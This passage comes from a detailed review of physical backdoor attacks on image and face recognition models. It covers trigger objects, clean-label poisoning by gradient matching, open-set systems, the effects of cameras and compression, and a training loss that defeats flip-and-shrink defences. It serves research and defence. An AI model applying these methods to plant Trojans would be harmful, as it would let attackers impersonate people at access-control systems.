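Their small experiment with household objects is harder to interpret. They stuck a yellow smiley on objects such as mugs, backpacks and running shoes, and both clean accuracy and attack success were around 90% or higher once 10% of the training pictures were poisoned. But the clean pictures came from ImageNet, a large public collection, while the researchers took all the sticker pictures in their own surroundings. The model could have learned to tell the two sources apart, for instance by their backgrounds, and relied little on the sticker.

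### The same faces in training and testing

The near-perfect rates in the table and the uneven results with real glasses come from different kinds of test, so they don't show that the technique improved between 2017 and 2020. Wenger and colleagues picked the poisoned training photographs at random and tested on the rest, so the same ten people appear in both sets. A model can do well on such a test by learning separately for each volunteer that Alice in sunglasses is Bob, and so on, without learning the general rule that *anyone* in sunglasses is Bob. Chen and colleagues kept the tested person out of training, so their model had to apply the trigger to a new face.

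Which test matters more depends on the attacker. An employee whose own photographs are in the company's training data is like a volunteer in the larger study. An outsider who hopes to get in by wearing the right sunglasses is more like one of the five friends, so the high rates may not apply.

The poisoning rates were also very different, and with so many differences, the gap between the two sets of results can't be attributed to any one of them.

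### Why earrings fail

The earrings were about as small as the tattoos, which worked, so Wenger and colleagues suspected that the earrings failed because of their position. They first drew class activation maps, which mark the parts of a picture that contribute most to a model's answer. Even in a model trained with earrings as the trigger, the maps highlighted the middle of the face. That makes sense, because the network's earlier training was all in telling faces apart, which would have done little to make it use the edges.

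Next they moved the earring around the picture with editing software and trained three new models for each position. The success rate fell as the earring moved away from the centre of the face. Then they placed the sunglasses and the bandana at the neck and the earring in the middle of the face. Clean accuracy is again in brackets.

| Object | Network | On the face | Off the face |
|---|---|---|---|
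| Earrings | VGG16 | 99% (100%) | 69% (91%) |
| Earrings | DenseNet | 100% (93%) | 86% (63%) |
| Earrings | ResNet50 | 98% (85%) | 58% (88%) |
| Bandana | VGG16 | 98% (100%) | 72% (93%) |
| Bandana | DenseNet | 98% (94%) | 95% (64%) |
| Bandana | ResNet50 | 99% (100%) | 88% (66%) |
| Sunglasses | VGG16 | 99% (100%) | 81% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | DenseNet | 95% (98%) | 100% (82%) |
| Sunglasses | ResNet50 | 100% (100%) | 73% (78%) |

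The researchers conclude that triggers fail when they are not on the face, whatever the object. The VGG16 rows support this. In the DenseNet rows, sunglasses at the neck reached 100%, but the models' clean accuracy explains most of that result. When these models got a clean photograph wrong, they tended to answer with the target person. Wenger and colleagues think the models could not make much use of an object at the edge of the picture, and instead linked the target to facial features that happened to appear in the poisoned photographs. A model that names the target too readily will also do so for many people with sunglasses, and the success rate counts those answers as if the trigger had caused them.

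The finding applies to networks that take cropped faces as input. A network that classifies whole scenes has no such fixed area of focus, and the smiley stickers could be anywhere on a mug or a shoe.

### Attackers with less access

In the main experiment, the attacker had photographs of everyone in the dataset wearing the object, which few real attackers could arrange. Wenger and colleagues therefore added their ten volunteers to a collection of 65 public figures and let the attacker poison only the volunteers' photographs. A quarter of the photographs the attacker contributed showed the object, and the target was one of the public figures. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with the sunglasses, 99% with the filled-in tattoo, 98% with the bandana, 97% with the outline tattoo, 85% with the dot stickers and 68% with the white tape. In models with up to 500 people, the success rate stayed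 above 95% for the sunglasses and the bandana.

In perhaps the most realistic version of the attack, a few insiders contribute photographs of themselves and later pass for somebody they have never met. The researchers still didn't test it with strangers, because they had photographed only the volunteers with the objects.

An attacker who cannot photograph anyone might instead paste the trigger onto existing photographs. To test this, the researchers photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out, and laid them over clean photographs of the volunteers. They trained models on the pasted pictures at poisoning rates from 0 to 40%, then tested each model on pasted pictures and on photographs of people wearing the real objects. The attack's success rates on the two kinds of pictures stayed close to each other as the poisoning rate rose.

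This result seems to conflict with that of Chen and colleagues, who needed real photographs as well as ones with pasted glasses. The earlier study used faint pasted glasses, far fewer samples and unfamiliar faces, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. The result also doesn't extend to everything a camera might see. *BadDet+*, a 2026 study of Trojans in object detectors, cites Doan and colleagues (2024) as warning that synthetic triggers carry over poorly to real traffic signs.

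*Trembling triggers* (Pasquini and Böhme, 2020) tested a printed trigger in front of a live webcam. The test used a face recognition model that Liu, Ma and colleagues had published with a Trojan already in it. The trigger was their square of odd colours, which the model had been trained on only as an edit to image files. Pasquini and Böhme printed the square, mounted it on a rigid backing with a handle, and asked eight volunteers to hold it next to their faces. A red frame on the screen showed where to hold it. For each of these pictures, they made a digital counterpart by inserting the original square into a clean picture of the same person.

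The printed square set off the Trojan about as often as the digital one, across different rooms and lighting. The model's confidence was usually lower with the printed square, and the drop was larger for some volunteers than for others. The model was not trained to recognize any of the eight volunteers, so the Trojan did work for strangers. Strangers were an easier test, though, because the model had no correct name for their faces. In tests with edited image files, the same trigger worked almost every time on strangers, but about 89% of the time on people the model was trained to recognize. The red frame also helped, and an attacker at a locked door would have to find the right position without one.

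### Poisoned photographs that do not show the object

Mislabeled ("dirty-label") photographs are especially easy to catch when everyone in them wears the same sunglasses. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tried to plant the same Trojan with correctly labeled photographs in which nobody wears the sunglasses.

Their attacker takes some ordinary photographs of Bob and adds faint, carefully computed noise. In the most successful method, gradient matching, the idea is as follows. During training, each picture pushes the model's parameters in some direction, given by the gradient of the loss. The attacker first works out the push that photographs of Alice in sunglasses would give if they carried the label "Bob". Then a program adjusts the noise $\delta$ on Bob's photographs until they give a push in nearly the same direction:

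$$\min_{\delta}\;\; 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{Bob}+\delta} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{Alice in sunglasses}\to\text{Bob}}}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L_{\text{Bob}+\delta} \rVert \; \lVert \nabla_\theta L_{\text{Alice in sunglasses}\to\text{Bob}} \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two pushes, so it equals 1 when they point the same way. Training on the noisy photographs of Bob then moves the model roughly where the mislabeled photographs would have moved it. The attacker needs photographs of Alice in the sunglasses for the calculation but never has to add them to the dataset. The study also assumes that the attacker knows the architecture of the victim's model and has access to the training data.

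Dao and colleagues followed the design of Wenger and colleagues, photographing ten volunteers with seven objects and collecting 21,238 images. They measured the poisoning rate as a percentage of the target's own photographs. If all ten people had equal numbers of pictures, a 10% rate would be about 1% of the whole training set, far less than the 15–25% Wenger and colleagues used.

When sunglasses were the trigger and 5% of the target's photographs were poisoned with noise of up to 16 steps out of 255, gradient matching succeeded between 85.0% and 99.4% of the time for five pairs of people. With a limit of 8 steps, the success rate was 97.2% for one pair and between 0 and 22.7% for the other four. Because noise of 16 steps can be visible, the researchers added a penalty that keeps the noise smooth and makes it follow the content of the picture. For one pair with a limit of 8 steps, the penalty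 raised the success rate from 51.9% to 97.8%. It also made the poisoned photographs closer to the originals, raising the PSNR from 29.8 to 36.9 decibels.

For comparison, the researchers tried the obvious clean-label method, which is to add genuine, correctly labeled photographs of the target in sunglasses. It failed completely for four of the five pairs of people. For the fifth pair, it succeeded 81.5% of the time when these photographs made up 10% of the target's pictures. Even without them, the model gave the target's label to about 26% of the photographs of the other person in sunglasses. That target wore eyeglasses in some of the ordinary pictures, and the researchers believe these resembled the sunglasses. An attacker could choose a target whose eyeglasses resemble the trigger.

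The noise evidently contains information about both the person and the object. When enlarged, it shows the outlines of sunglasses, or of a fake beard when that is the trigger. In another test, the researchers removed every photograph of the person who would wear the trigger, gave that person's label to the poisoned photographs of the target, and trained a new model. The new model recognised the removed person in 75% of real photographs that were not in its training data, and gave that label to none of 200 random faces.

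How well an object works depends on who wears it and who the target is. The table gives results for two pairs of people, with 8 steps of noise, no smoothing penalty, and 10% of the target's photographs poisoned.

| Object | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Fake beard | 71.1% | 97.8% |
| Headband | 8.3% | 0% |
| Hat | 62.8% | 19.7% |
| Sticker | 0% | 65.1% |
| Sunglasses | 46.6% | 25.3% |
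| Face mask | 93.7% | 58.5% |

Earrings again did badly, but the order of the other objects varied too much between pairs for a ranking to mean much. Dao and colleagues propose that an object works best when it hides the features the model uses to recognise the wearer, or when it resembles something in the target's photographs. A comparison of two wearers with the same target fits the first idea. The attack succeeded 99.0% of the time for the wearer whom the clean model had more trouble recognising with the object on, and 86.8% of the time for the other.

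The attack was much less successful on animals, possibly because a tennis ball next to a cat leaves the whole cat visible, whereas sunglasses hide a person's eyes. The researchers photographed cats with a tennis ball and tried to make a model classify them as foxes, kangaroos and other mammals. With 16 steps of noise and 10% of the target animal's pictures poisoned, the success rate ranged from 10.3% to 36.3%.

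This Trojan is meant to respond to one person only. Other volunteers got the target label 12.5% of the time when they wore the fake beard and 13.9% of the time when they wore the sunglasses, so a colleague who owned the same sunglasses could give the attack away. Adding a term to the calculation to push other people's photographs away from the target cut these rates to 3.9% and 2.5%, and the attack still succeeded almost as often.

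### Objects already in public datasets

The work of collecting thousands of photographs of people in bandanas has held back research on physical triggers. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, realised that public collections already contain many pictures with two objects in them. If a collection has many pictures of guitars, some with people in jeans and some without, an attacker can relabel the ones with jeans and keep the other labels unchanged. Jeans then become the trigger, and the attacker doesn't have to take or edit any photographs.

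To find suitable objects, the researchers turned each collection into a network in which each point is a kind of object and each line records how many pictures contain both objects it connects. A good trigger often appears with many other kinds of object. From those, the researchers chose a set that rarely appear with one another, because otherwise the model might associate the target label with one of the other objects in the picture.

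They searched ImageNet and Open Images, two large public image collections, and kept groups of at least five classes where each class had 200 clean pictures and 50 with the trigger. They dropped human features such as eyes and hands because these appear by accident in too many pictures. Jeans could serve as a trigger for guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas, a chain-link fence for tigers and cougars, and a doormat for several breeds of dog.

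The Trojans trained on these pictures were much weaker than those in the face experiments. With 20% of the training pictures poisoned, models trained on Open Images gave the target label to 68% of test pictures with the trigger. Their clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a Trojan. Skipping the step that separates the neighbours lowered clean accuracy to 58% and attack success to 63%. A model that loses seven points of accuracy and misses a third of its triggers would not be much use to an attacker, though the researchers call the performance high. One likely reason for the weaker results is that the jeans in a public collection differ in colour and cut and may be half out of the picture, whereas every volunteer in the face studies wore the same bandana.

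Common objects also make the Trojan easier to discover. So many people wear jeans that ordinary users would keep setting it off, and someone would soon notice that the model does badly on guitars. This matters less for research, and the researchers offer their method mainly as a source of test data. They warn that its results depend on how accurately a dataset's labels list the objects in each picture, and public labels are often messy.

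These triggers still need an attacker to change the labels, unlike the natural Trojans that models pick up from honest data. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found 315 such natural weaknesses in 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet.

### Face recognition as companies use it

The face models in most of these experiments choose from a fixed list of people. This is called closed-set recognition, and it suits a Trojan because there is always a target label to attach the trigger to. Practical systems are commonly open-set. The network turns a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system compares it with the stored embeddings of enrolled people. If the closest one is similar enough, the system accepts the match. Otherwise, it treats the face as unknown. A company can enrol a new employee without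 retraining the network, so the person the attacker wants to impersonate may not have been in the training data.

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that older attacks carry over poorly to open-set recognition. When they planted a Trojan by training a network as a classifier and then used the network for open-set recognition, it made so many mistakes on clean faces that nobody would be likely to deploy it, and the trigger also worked badly. They then designed a new loss function for planting Trojans in open-set models, and trained several high-performing systems with both physical and digital triggers. To use that function, an attacker has to control the training itself, which requires much more access than contributing a few photographs.

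A deployed system also includes software that finds the face and lines it up before the network recognises it. In *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) examined whole systems, in 20 configurations and 15 attack cases. They planted Trojans in the face detector that made it report a face where there was none, or misplace the points that mark the eyes, nose and mouth. They also planted Trojans in the networks that produce embeddings. They conclude that a Trojan in a single component can be enough to get past the entire system. The danger looks less direct than in the experiments on ten volunteers, because the trigger has to work through several stages, but it also looks wider, because any of those stages may come from an outside supplier.

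An attacker can also exploit open-set systems without a Trojan. In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an insider enrolled while wearing a specially computed patch. The system stored an embedding dominated by the patch, so other people who wore the same patch could pass as the insider. The attack worked on six face recognition models, five commercial services and three physical devices, with success rates of up to 100%. To someone at the door, it would look just like a physical Trojan, but an inspection of the model would find nothing, because the network is unchanged and only one entry in the database of enrolled faces is poisoned.

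## What the camera and later processing do to a trigger

Each stage of the imaging chain changes a trigger, and the damage depends heavily on the kind of trigger. A faint watermark changes each pixel by a few levels out of 255, a small patch fills a few pixels with strong contrast, and a pair of sunglasses may be 60 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels across.

Most of the evidence comes from software that imitates one stage of capture or processing at a time, which takes little effort and is easy to repeat. A real photograph goes through all the stages, and digital triggers have often been much less effective in tests with real photographs.

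### Distance and angle

When someone steps back from a camera, their face and everything on it take up fewer pixels. Face recognition software then enlarges the face to a standard size, but it can't restore the lost detail. Sunglasses keep their outline, while a small patch may blur into the skin around it. The camera affects a watermark only if somebody photographs it on a print or a screen, and any details too fine for the camera to resolve are then lost.

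*Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) considers the changes in angle, distance, rotation, brightness and noise that a trigger on a face is most likely to undergo. It simulates changes in distance by scaling the face image to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its size. This makes sunglasses 60 pixels wide 48 to 72 pixels wide, which are still easy to recognise, but a patch 3 pixels wide becomes 2.4 to 3.6 pixels wide, which a pixel grid can only approximate.

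Movement also changes the trigger's position. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, using a 3-by-3-pixel black and grey square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. Moving the square two or three pixels in the test images cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Two pixels is about 6% of the image width, and a slightly different camera position could easily cause a shift of that size.

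A fine pattern spread over the whole image can be even more sensitive to position, although it withstands noise very well. As an illustration, take a flat grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has $N = 50{,}176$ pixels in all. The trigger raises or lowers each pixel by 3 levels at random. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels then hides the trigger in any single pixel. A simple linear detector that knows the pattern measures how far each pixel is from grey, reverses the sign wherever the pattern is negative, and adds up the results. The trigger contributes 3 at every pixel, or $3N$ in total, while the noise mostly cancels out and leaves a typical error of $5\sqrt{N}$:

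$$\frac{3N}{5\sqrt{N}} = \frac{3\sqrt{N}}{5} = \frac{3 \times 224}{5} \approx 134$$

The trigger therefore stands out by about 134 standard deviations, and would still stand out by 13 with ten times the noise. But if the pattern shifts sideways by one pixel, the detector compares each pixel with the value meant for its neighbour. Neighbouring values in a random pattern are unrelated, so the expected match falls to zero.

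Larger shapes lose much less overlap when shifted. After a sideways shift of two pixels, a 3-pixel-wide patch still covers 33% of its original area, while 60-pixel-wide sunglasses cover 97%. A coarser version of the watermark would also lose less. If it consisted of random squares 8 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift would leave an expected match of 7/8.

Real networks are more flexible than this detector, because their sliding filters can learn to respond to a texture wherever it appears. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a trigger that makes alternate pixels lighter and darker by 10 steps. A one-pixel shift inverts this pattern. Yet 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 were enough for a 95.72% success rate, even though training applied the usual random spatial changes to the images. The network probably learned the texture rather than a fixed grid of values. The calculation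 shows how much a shift can weaken the response to a fine pattern, but the actual effect depends on the network and its training.

### Lighting

Dimmer light reduces the contrast between a trigger and its surroundings. If every pixel value in an image halves, a watermark that changed pixel values by 3 levels now changes them by 1.5, and rounding to whole numbers distorts it further. A small bright patch turns grey. Large objects also change colour and brightness, but the model can also recognise them by their shape.

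In a second test, Li, Zhai and colleagues kept their square in place and changed the brightness of its grey pixels, which had a value of 128 during training. Lower values cut the success rate sharply, while higher values made little difference, probably because the network had learned to respond to the contrast between the grey and black pixels, which lower values reduce and higher values increase. Li, Zhai and colleagues warn that this simple test can't establish exactly how a trigger's appearance affects its success. The test is also only a rough stand-in for poor light, because they changed only the square. A dark room dims the whole scene, and most cameras respond with a longer exposure or by amplifying the signal, which adds noise.

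### Focus and sensor noise

An out-of-focus lens or a moving subject spreads the light from each point over several pixels. In the grey-image illustration, replacing each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 square would cut the expected match to one ninth. If the sensor noise were added after the blur, the trigger would stand out by 15 standard deviations instead of 134. The blur would also spread a patch 3 pixels wide over an area 5 pixels wide and make it much fainter, but it would only soften the edges of a pair of sunglasses.

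Wenger and colleagues tested such effects on their photographs of people wearing real objects. They used software to degrade the test photographs, which were 224 pixels wide, and did not change the trained models. They applied Gaussian blur with a kernel of up to 40 pixels, noise with a standard deviation of up to 60 levels, and increasingly heavy JPEG compression. The sunglasses and the bandana often still produced the target label after the models had started to misidentify people in photographs without a trigger. With some of the smaller objects, attack success and accuracy on trigger-free photographs fell together.

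Poor image quality doesn't reliably protect a system from a large physical trigger, and may reduce the system's accuracy before it stops the attack. However, part of the effect could arise because a model that makes many mistakes may assign the target label too often, as in the earring experiments. The published graphs don't show how many degraded photographs without the object also received that label.

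Their models also trained on copies of the clean and poisoned photographs that were randomly flipped, rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 10% of their width or height (about 22 pixels). Engineers commonly do this to improve accuracy when they have few photographs, but it also teaches a model to recognise a trigger in different positions. The later stages of this comparison therefore reflect the training as well as the size of the objects.

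In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran similar simulations on digital triggers, using photographs of dogs. Noise and JPEG compression disabled almost all the invisible triggers. Heavy blur also disabled some visible ones.

### Compression

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and calculates how much of each of 64 frequencies a block contains. It then rounds each amount to the nearest multiple of a step fixed for that frequency. The steps are mostly larger for high frequencies, because people are less likely to notice the loss of fine detail. An amount smaller than half a step becomes zero and is lost.

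JPEG compression badly damages the random watermark in the illustration. The watermark's 3-level changes typically contribute about 3 at each frequency. At quality 50 on JPEG's scale of 1 to 100, the standard rounding steps for brightness range from 10 to 121. On a flat grey image without noise, almost every contribution would be less than half a step, so compression would round it to zero and erase nearly the whole pattern. Sunglasses contribute much larger amounts, mostly at low frequencies, and survive with slightly rougher edges.

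Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, measured how compression affects three digital triggers: a pattern of random noise, the word "TEST" written on the image, and the kind of patch that Liu, Ma and colleagues computed from a model's own neurons. They trained ordinary Trojans on uncompressed images, then compressed the test images with JPEG, JPEG 2000 and WebP, using quality 50 for JPEG and WebP.

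| Trigger | Images | Uncompressed | JPEG | JPEG 2000 | WebP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | 100% | 6.6% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| "TEST" | CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| Computed patch | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 54.7% | 79.8% | 75.4% |
| Random noise | Faces, 224 pixels wide | 100% | 11.5% | 14.6% | 12.9% |
| "TEST" | Faces | 99.8% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| Computed patch | Faces | 99.8% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 96.3% |

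The noise failed at both image sizes. The two visible triggers did better on the larger images, probably because a mark that covers the same share of a face photograph has 49 times as many pixels as it would in CIFAR-10. JPEG's blocks stay the same size, so each block contains a smaller and simpler piece of the mark. Xue and colleagues also trained versions to tolerate compression by adding compressed copies of the poisoned images to the training data.

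An attacker who only supplies training data faces compression earlier, when someone stores or uploads the poisoned images. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, compressed every image, clean and poisoned, before using it. They tested the faint colour ripple of Wang, Yao and colleagues, the warping trigger of Nguyen and Tran, and BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colours in an image. On CIFAR-10, with the images enlarged to 64 pixels across, the three attacks succeeded as follows with one type of network, ResNet18:

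| Compression method | Colour ripple | Fewer colours | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mbt-2018, a neural network | 12.5% | 44.2% | 77.6% |
| JPEG 2000 | 12.4% | 48.3% | 75.1% |
| BPG | 13.1% | 45.0% | 77.0% |

Warping did best because it moves edges, which compression has to preserve, whereas the ripple consists of fine detail that compression removes. But the advantage depended on the network, and with the smaller MobileNetV2, warping succeeded only 16.7% of the time after compression with Mbt-2018.

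On road signs, two clean-label methods succeeded only 10.0% and 17.3% of the time after compression. The less successful one uses gradient matching, as did Dao and colleagues' best method for planting a physical trigger with correctly labeled photographs. An attacker may therefore have trouble planting such a Trojan through a website that compresses uploads, even if the trigger itself, such as a pair of sunglasses, would survive compression.

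Some invisible triggers, such as the StegaStamp watermark, can mostly survive JPEG compression. *GhostSplat* (2026), an attack on models that build a 3D scene from a few photographs, uses smooth, medium-frequency waves for this purpose. Its design trades off how hard the trigger is to see, how well it survives compression, blur and resizing, and whether it has enough structure for the model to tell it from other patterns.

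Heavy compression can also make the defender's model less accurate. *BadDet+* tested JPEG on two object detectors containing its own Trojans, which were designed to be robust. Compression weakened the Trojans somewhat, but mainly at levels that also made the detectors worse at finding ordinary objects. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which studies a way to detect Trojans in image encoders, found signs that one digital trigger had stopped working on some images, but only at quality 20, the lowest setting it tried.

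### Cropping and resizing

Resizing an image to fit the network removes fine detail. Suppose the software shrinks a face from 1,000 pixels wide to the network's 224 by averaging pixels. Each new pixel then combines about 20 original pixels, which reduces the random 3-level watermark to about 0.7 levels. Halving the image's width and height by averaging 2-by-2 squares would completely erase a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard like that of Yang and colleagues, since each square contains two lighter and two darker pixels.

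Cropping can cut off a patch near the edge of the image. Wang, Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their experiments by placing a patch 44 pixels from the right edge and 66 from the bottom. A patch that stays in the image will still move if the crop changes slightly, as it does when face detection software draws its box a few pixels to one side.

Li, Zhai and colleagues measured the combined effect of resizing and movement. They shrank CIFAR-10 test images by a few pixels and placed them at random within a black border that restored the original size. With one of their two networks, shrinking by two pixels cut the success rate of the small square from 100% to 22.7% and of a blended pattern from 100% to 40.8%. Shrinking by four pixels cut both to below 2%, while clean accuracy fell by about three or four percentage points. Mirroring the images without resizing them also cut both success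 rates to about 1%, but a third trigger, which looked the same when mirrored, still worked 95.7% of the time. The researchers proposed these changes as a defence, but showed that an attacker can overcome them by applying similar changes during training.

### Printing and photographing an image again

Recapturing a digital trigger, by printing the image and photographing the print, exposes it to most of the imaging chain and to the limits of the printer. Li, Zhai and colleagues printed a few CIFAR-10 images with their square trigger and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary Trojan failed, while the one trained on altered images gave the target label every time.

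Wang, Chen and colleagues ran a larger test with eight published kinds of digital trigger. They printed the images and photographed them with an iPhone 12 in natural light, from 30 to 40 centimetres away. They also tested their own trigger, a red flower that a generative model painted into each picture. The table gives their results for photographs of dogs, using a ResNet-18 with 5% of its training images poisoned.

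| Trigger | Success, original file | Success, recaptured | Clean accuracy, recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white grid | 99.6% | 0% | 88.1% |
| Hello Kitty blended at 0.1 | 97.3% | 26.2% | 83.3% |
| Fewer colours | 91.3% | 9.5% | 71.4% |
| Pattern generated for each image | 99.7% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Faint stripes | 83.6% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Noise from an encoder | 99.4% | 0% | 81.0% |
| Patch computed from neurons | 99.1% | 7.1% | 78.6% |
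| Warping | 99.6% | 76.2% | 33.3% |
| Painted red flower | 95.7% | 97.6% | 92.9% |

Warping may not be a real exception, because its model got two thirds of the clean recaptured photographs wrong. In a similar test with pictures of food, and with 10% of the training images poisoned, the warping attack succeeded 96.7% of the time while clean accuracy was 3.3%. That model was probably giving the target label to nearly everything, so its success rate is weak evidence that the trigger worked. Nguyen and Tran's warping trigger had still worked after being photographed from a screen, but their model was much more accurate to begin with than the dog model, whose clean accuracy was only 66.5% even before printing.

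The samples are also small. The percentages for dogs are all multiples of 1/42 and those for food are multiples of 1/30, so each dog figure probably comes from 42 photographs and each food figure from 30. That is enough to show that a success rate near 100% has fallen sharply, but not to rank the triggers whose rates remained between 0 and 10%.

The failure of the black-and-white grid is harder to explain. It was 30 pixels wide in images 224 pixels across, so a shift of a few pixels would not have moved it far. Wang, Chen and colleagues mapped the areas each model relied on and found that, after recapture, the model no longer relied mainly on the grid. They believe the model had learned the grid's exact appearance, which printing and photography changed. Since colour, sharpness, size and angle all changed together, the test can't show which of them mattered most.

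The same kind of patch did better in some other systems. Wang, Chen and colleagues also trained two object detectors, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, to overlook every object in an image that contained a chequered patch. With 20% of the training images poisoned, the attack made YOLOv4 miss 97% of objects in the original files and 84% after recapture. For Faster R-CNN, the rates were 79% and 0%. In a face verification test, a chequered patch succeeded 84.8% of the time in the original files, 58.1% after recapture, and 68.8% when people wore a real piece of chequered paper on their faces. These face results may overstate the attack's success, since two triggers that apparently never worked well on faces still scored 48–49%, even in the original files.

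The results for dogs also contrast with the success of Pasquini and Böhme's printed square, in a test where only the trigger was printed and the camera recorded a real face. Wang, Chen and colleagues printed the entire image, which degraded the subject as well as the trigger. Their test is a good model of someone holding a printed photograph up to a camera, but a poorer one of someone wearing a sticker.

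A trigger's success after recapture doesn't show how well a real object would work. A recaptured flower is still the picture that the generative model painted, whereas real flowers vary in shape and size and may be partly hidden. The painted flower had a 97.6% success rate on the recaptured prints, but the same kind of Trojan had a 65% success rate on 100 photographs with real red flowers. That rate rose to 89% when 30% of the training images were poisoned.

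### Processing that adds a trigger

Cameras and later processing leave traces in images that an attacker can use as a trigger. Compression, for example, produces slight distortions that a model can learn to associate with the target label. But other people compress images too. When Li, Chen and Chen compressed all the images, including the clean ones, two earlier attacks of this kind had success rates of only 23.2% and 27.1% on CIFAR-10, because the distortions no longer set the poisoned images apart.

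They then designed an attack that requires control over how the poisoned images are compressed. Many compression programs can store some regions of an image in more detail than others. The attacker divides each poisoned image into a checkerboard and stores alternate squares in more detail, while clean images are compressed evenly. Any standard program can open the poisoned image, and the difference is hard to see. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time with every compression method they tried. Further JPEG compression by someone else weakened it. On road signs, the success rate with an 8-by-8 checkerboard was 96.6% after recompression at quality 90, 88.9% at 75 and 73.3% at 50.

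A camera can supply the trigger without any editing. Small differences between sensors and between processing programs leave a faint fingerprint in every picture a camera takes. *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging* (2023) trained models to give the attacker's chosen output for pictures from one particular camera and correct answers for pictures from others. The paper tested the attack on 21,500 images from various mobile phones and reports success rates comparable to those of well-known attacks. If a website accepts uploaded photographs, an attacker could trigger such a Trojan by taking one with the right phone. The Trojan would be of little use against a door camera, because the attacker doesn't choose that camera.

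## Training a Trojan to tolerate changes in its trigger

A shift of a few pixels can stop a Trojan from working, so a defender can alter every image slightly before giving it to the model. Li, Zhai and colleagues proposed flipping each image left to right or shrinking it within a black border, the changes that had disabled their small square trigger. The defender doesn't need to know where the trigger is, have clean training data or change the model, so even a company that sends its images to someone else's model could use this defence.

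An attacker can respond by making similar changes to the poisoned images during training, so that the model learns a range of appearances for the trigger instead of one. Researchers have applied the same idea to changes in lighting, camera angle and compression, and to triggers that can be any object of a certain kind, such as any red flower.

### Flipping, shrinking and the attacker's reply

Li, Zhai and colleagues tested the defence on three Trojans in a standard image network, VGG-19, trained on CIFAR-10. The patch attack used a 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner, and the blended attack mixed the same square into the image at a ratio of 0.2. The third, a clean-label attack, used a symmetrical pattern.

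Flipping the images stopped the first two attacks but not the one with the symmetrical trigger, and it lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Shrinking the images by four pixels brought the success rates of all three attacks below 4%, but reduced clean accuracy more than flipping did.

To overcome the defence, the attacker changes what training minimises. The joint loss of Wenger and colleagues becomes:

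$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\ell(\theta,\,g_\phi(x'_j),\,y_t)\big]$$

The function $g_\phi$ alters a poisoned image $x'_j$, and $\phi$ specifies whether to flip the image, how far to shrink it and where to place it. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\phi$ averages over all these settings. The loss is now low only if the model gives the target label to most versions of a poisoned image, so responding to one exact arrangement of pixels is no longer enough.

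Shrinking an image by $k$ whole pixels leaves $(k+1)^2$ places to put it. With $k$ from 0 to 4 and optional flipping, each poisoned image has 110 versions. Calculating the loss on all of them at every step would be slow, so the training program picks one at random each time it uses the image. Training VGG-19 took 164 passes through the images, so it used many versions of each poisoned image.

| Attack | Poisoned images in training | No defence | Flip | Shrink by 2 | Shrink by 4 |
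|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Unaltered | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Patch | Randomly altered | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | Unaltered | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Blended | Randomly altered | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Clean-label | Unaltered | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Clean-label | Randomly altered | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

After training on altered images, all three attacks succeeded at least 90.9% of the time against four-pixel shrinking. However, the clean-label attack's success rate on undefended images fell from 95.6% to 86.0%. Li, Zhai and colleagues attribute this partly to its smaller number of poisoned images. They poisoned a quarter of the target class, or 2.5% of the whole training set, whereas the other attacks used 20–25% of the whole set. On a second network, ResNet-34, the rate fell less, from 98.7% to 96.4%. The comparison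 covers only attack success, not how the added tolerance affected clean accuracy.

*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, explains that the researchers made the same random changes to the clean training images for this test. Otherwise, the model could have learned that a black border means the target label, and the defence itself would have set off the Trojan. This precaution makes the result more convincing, but it assumes that the attacker controls training or that the victim happens to alter all the training images in a similar way, because an attacker who only contributes images can't alter the others.

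The 2020 version also maps which pixels most affected the models' answers. When the researchers altered an image containing the trigger, an ordinary Trojaned model went back to relying on the object's outline, while a model trained on altered images still relied on the trigger.

Their physical evidence is limited. Besides the few printed CIFAR-10 images, they photographed some pictures quite unlike those in CIFAR-10. Again, only the tolerant Trojan responded, but they report no success rate.

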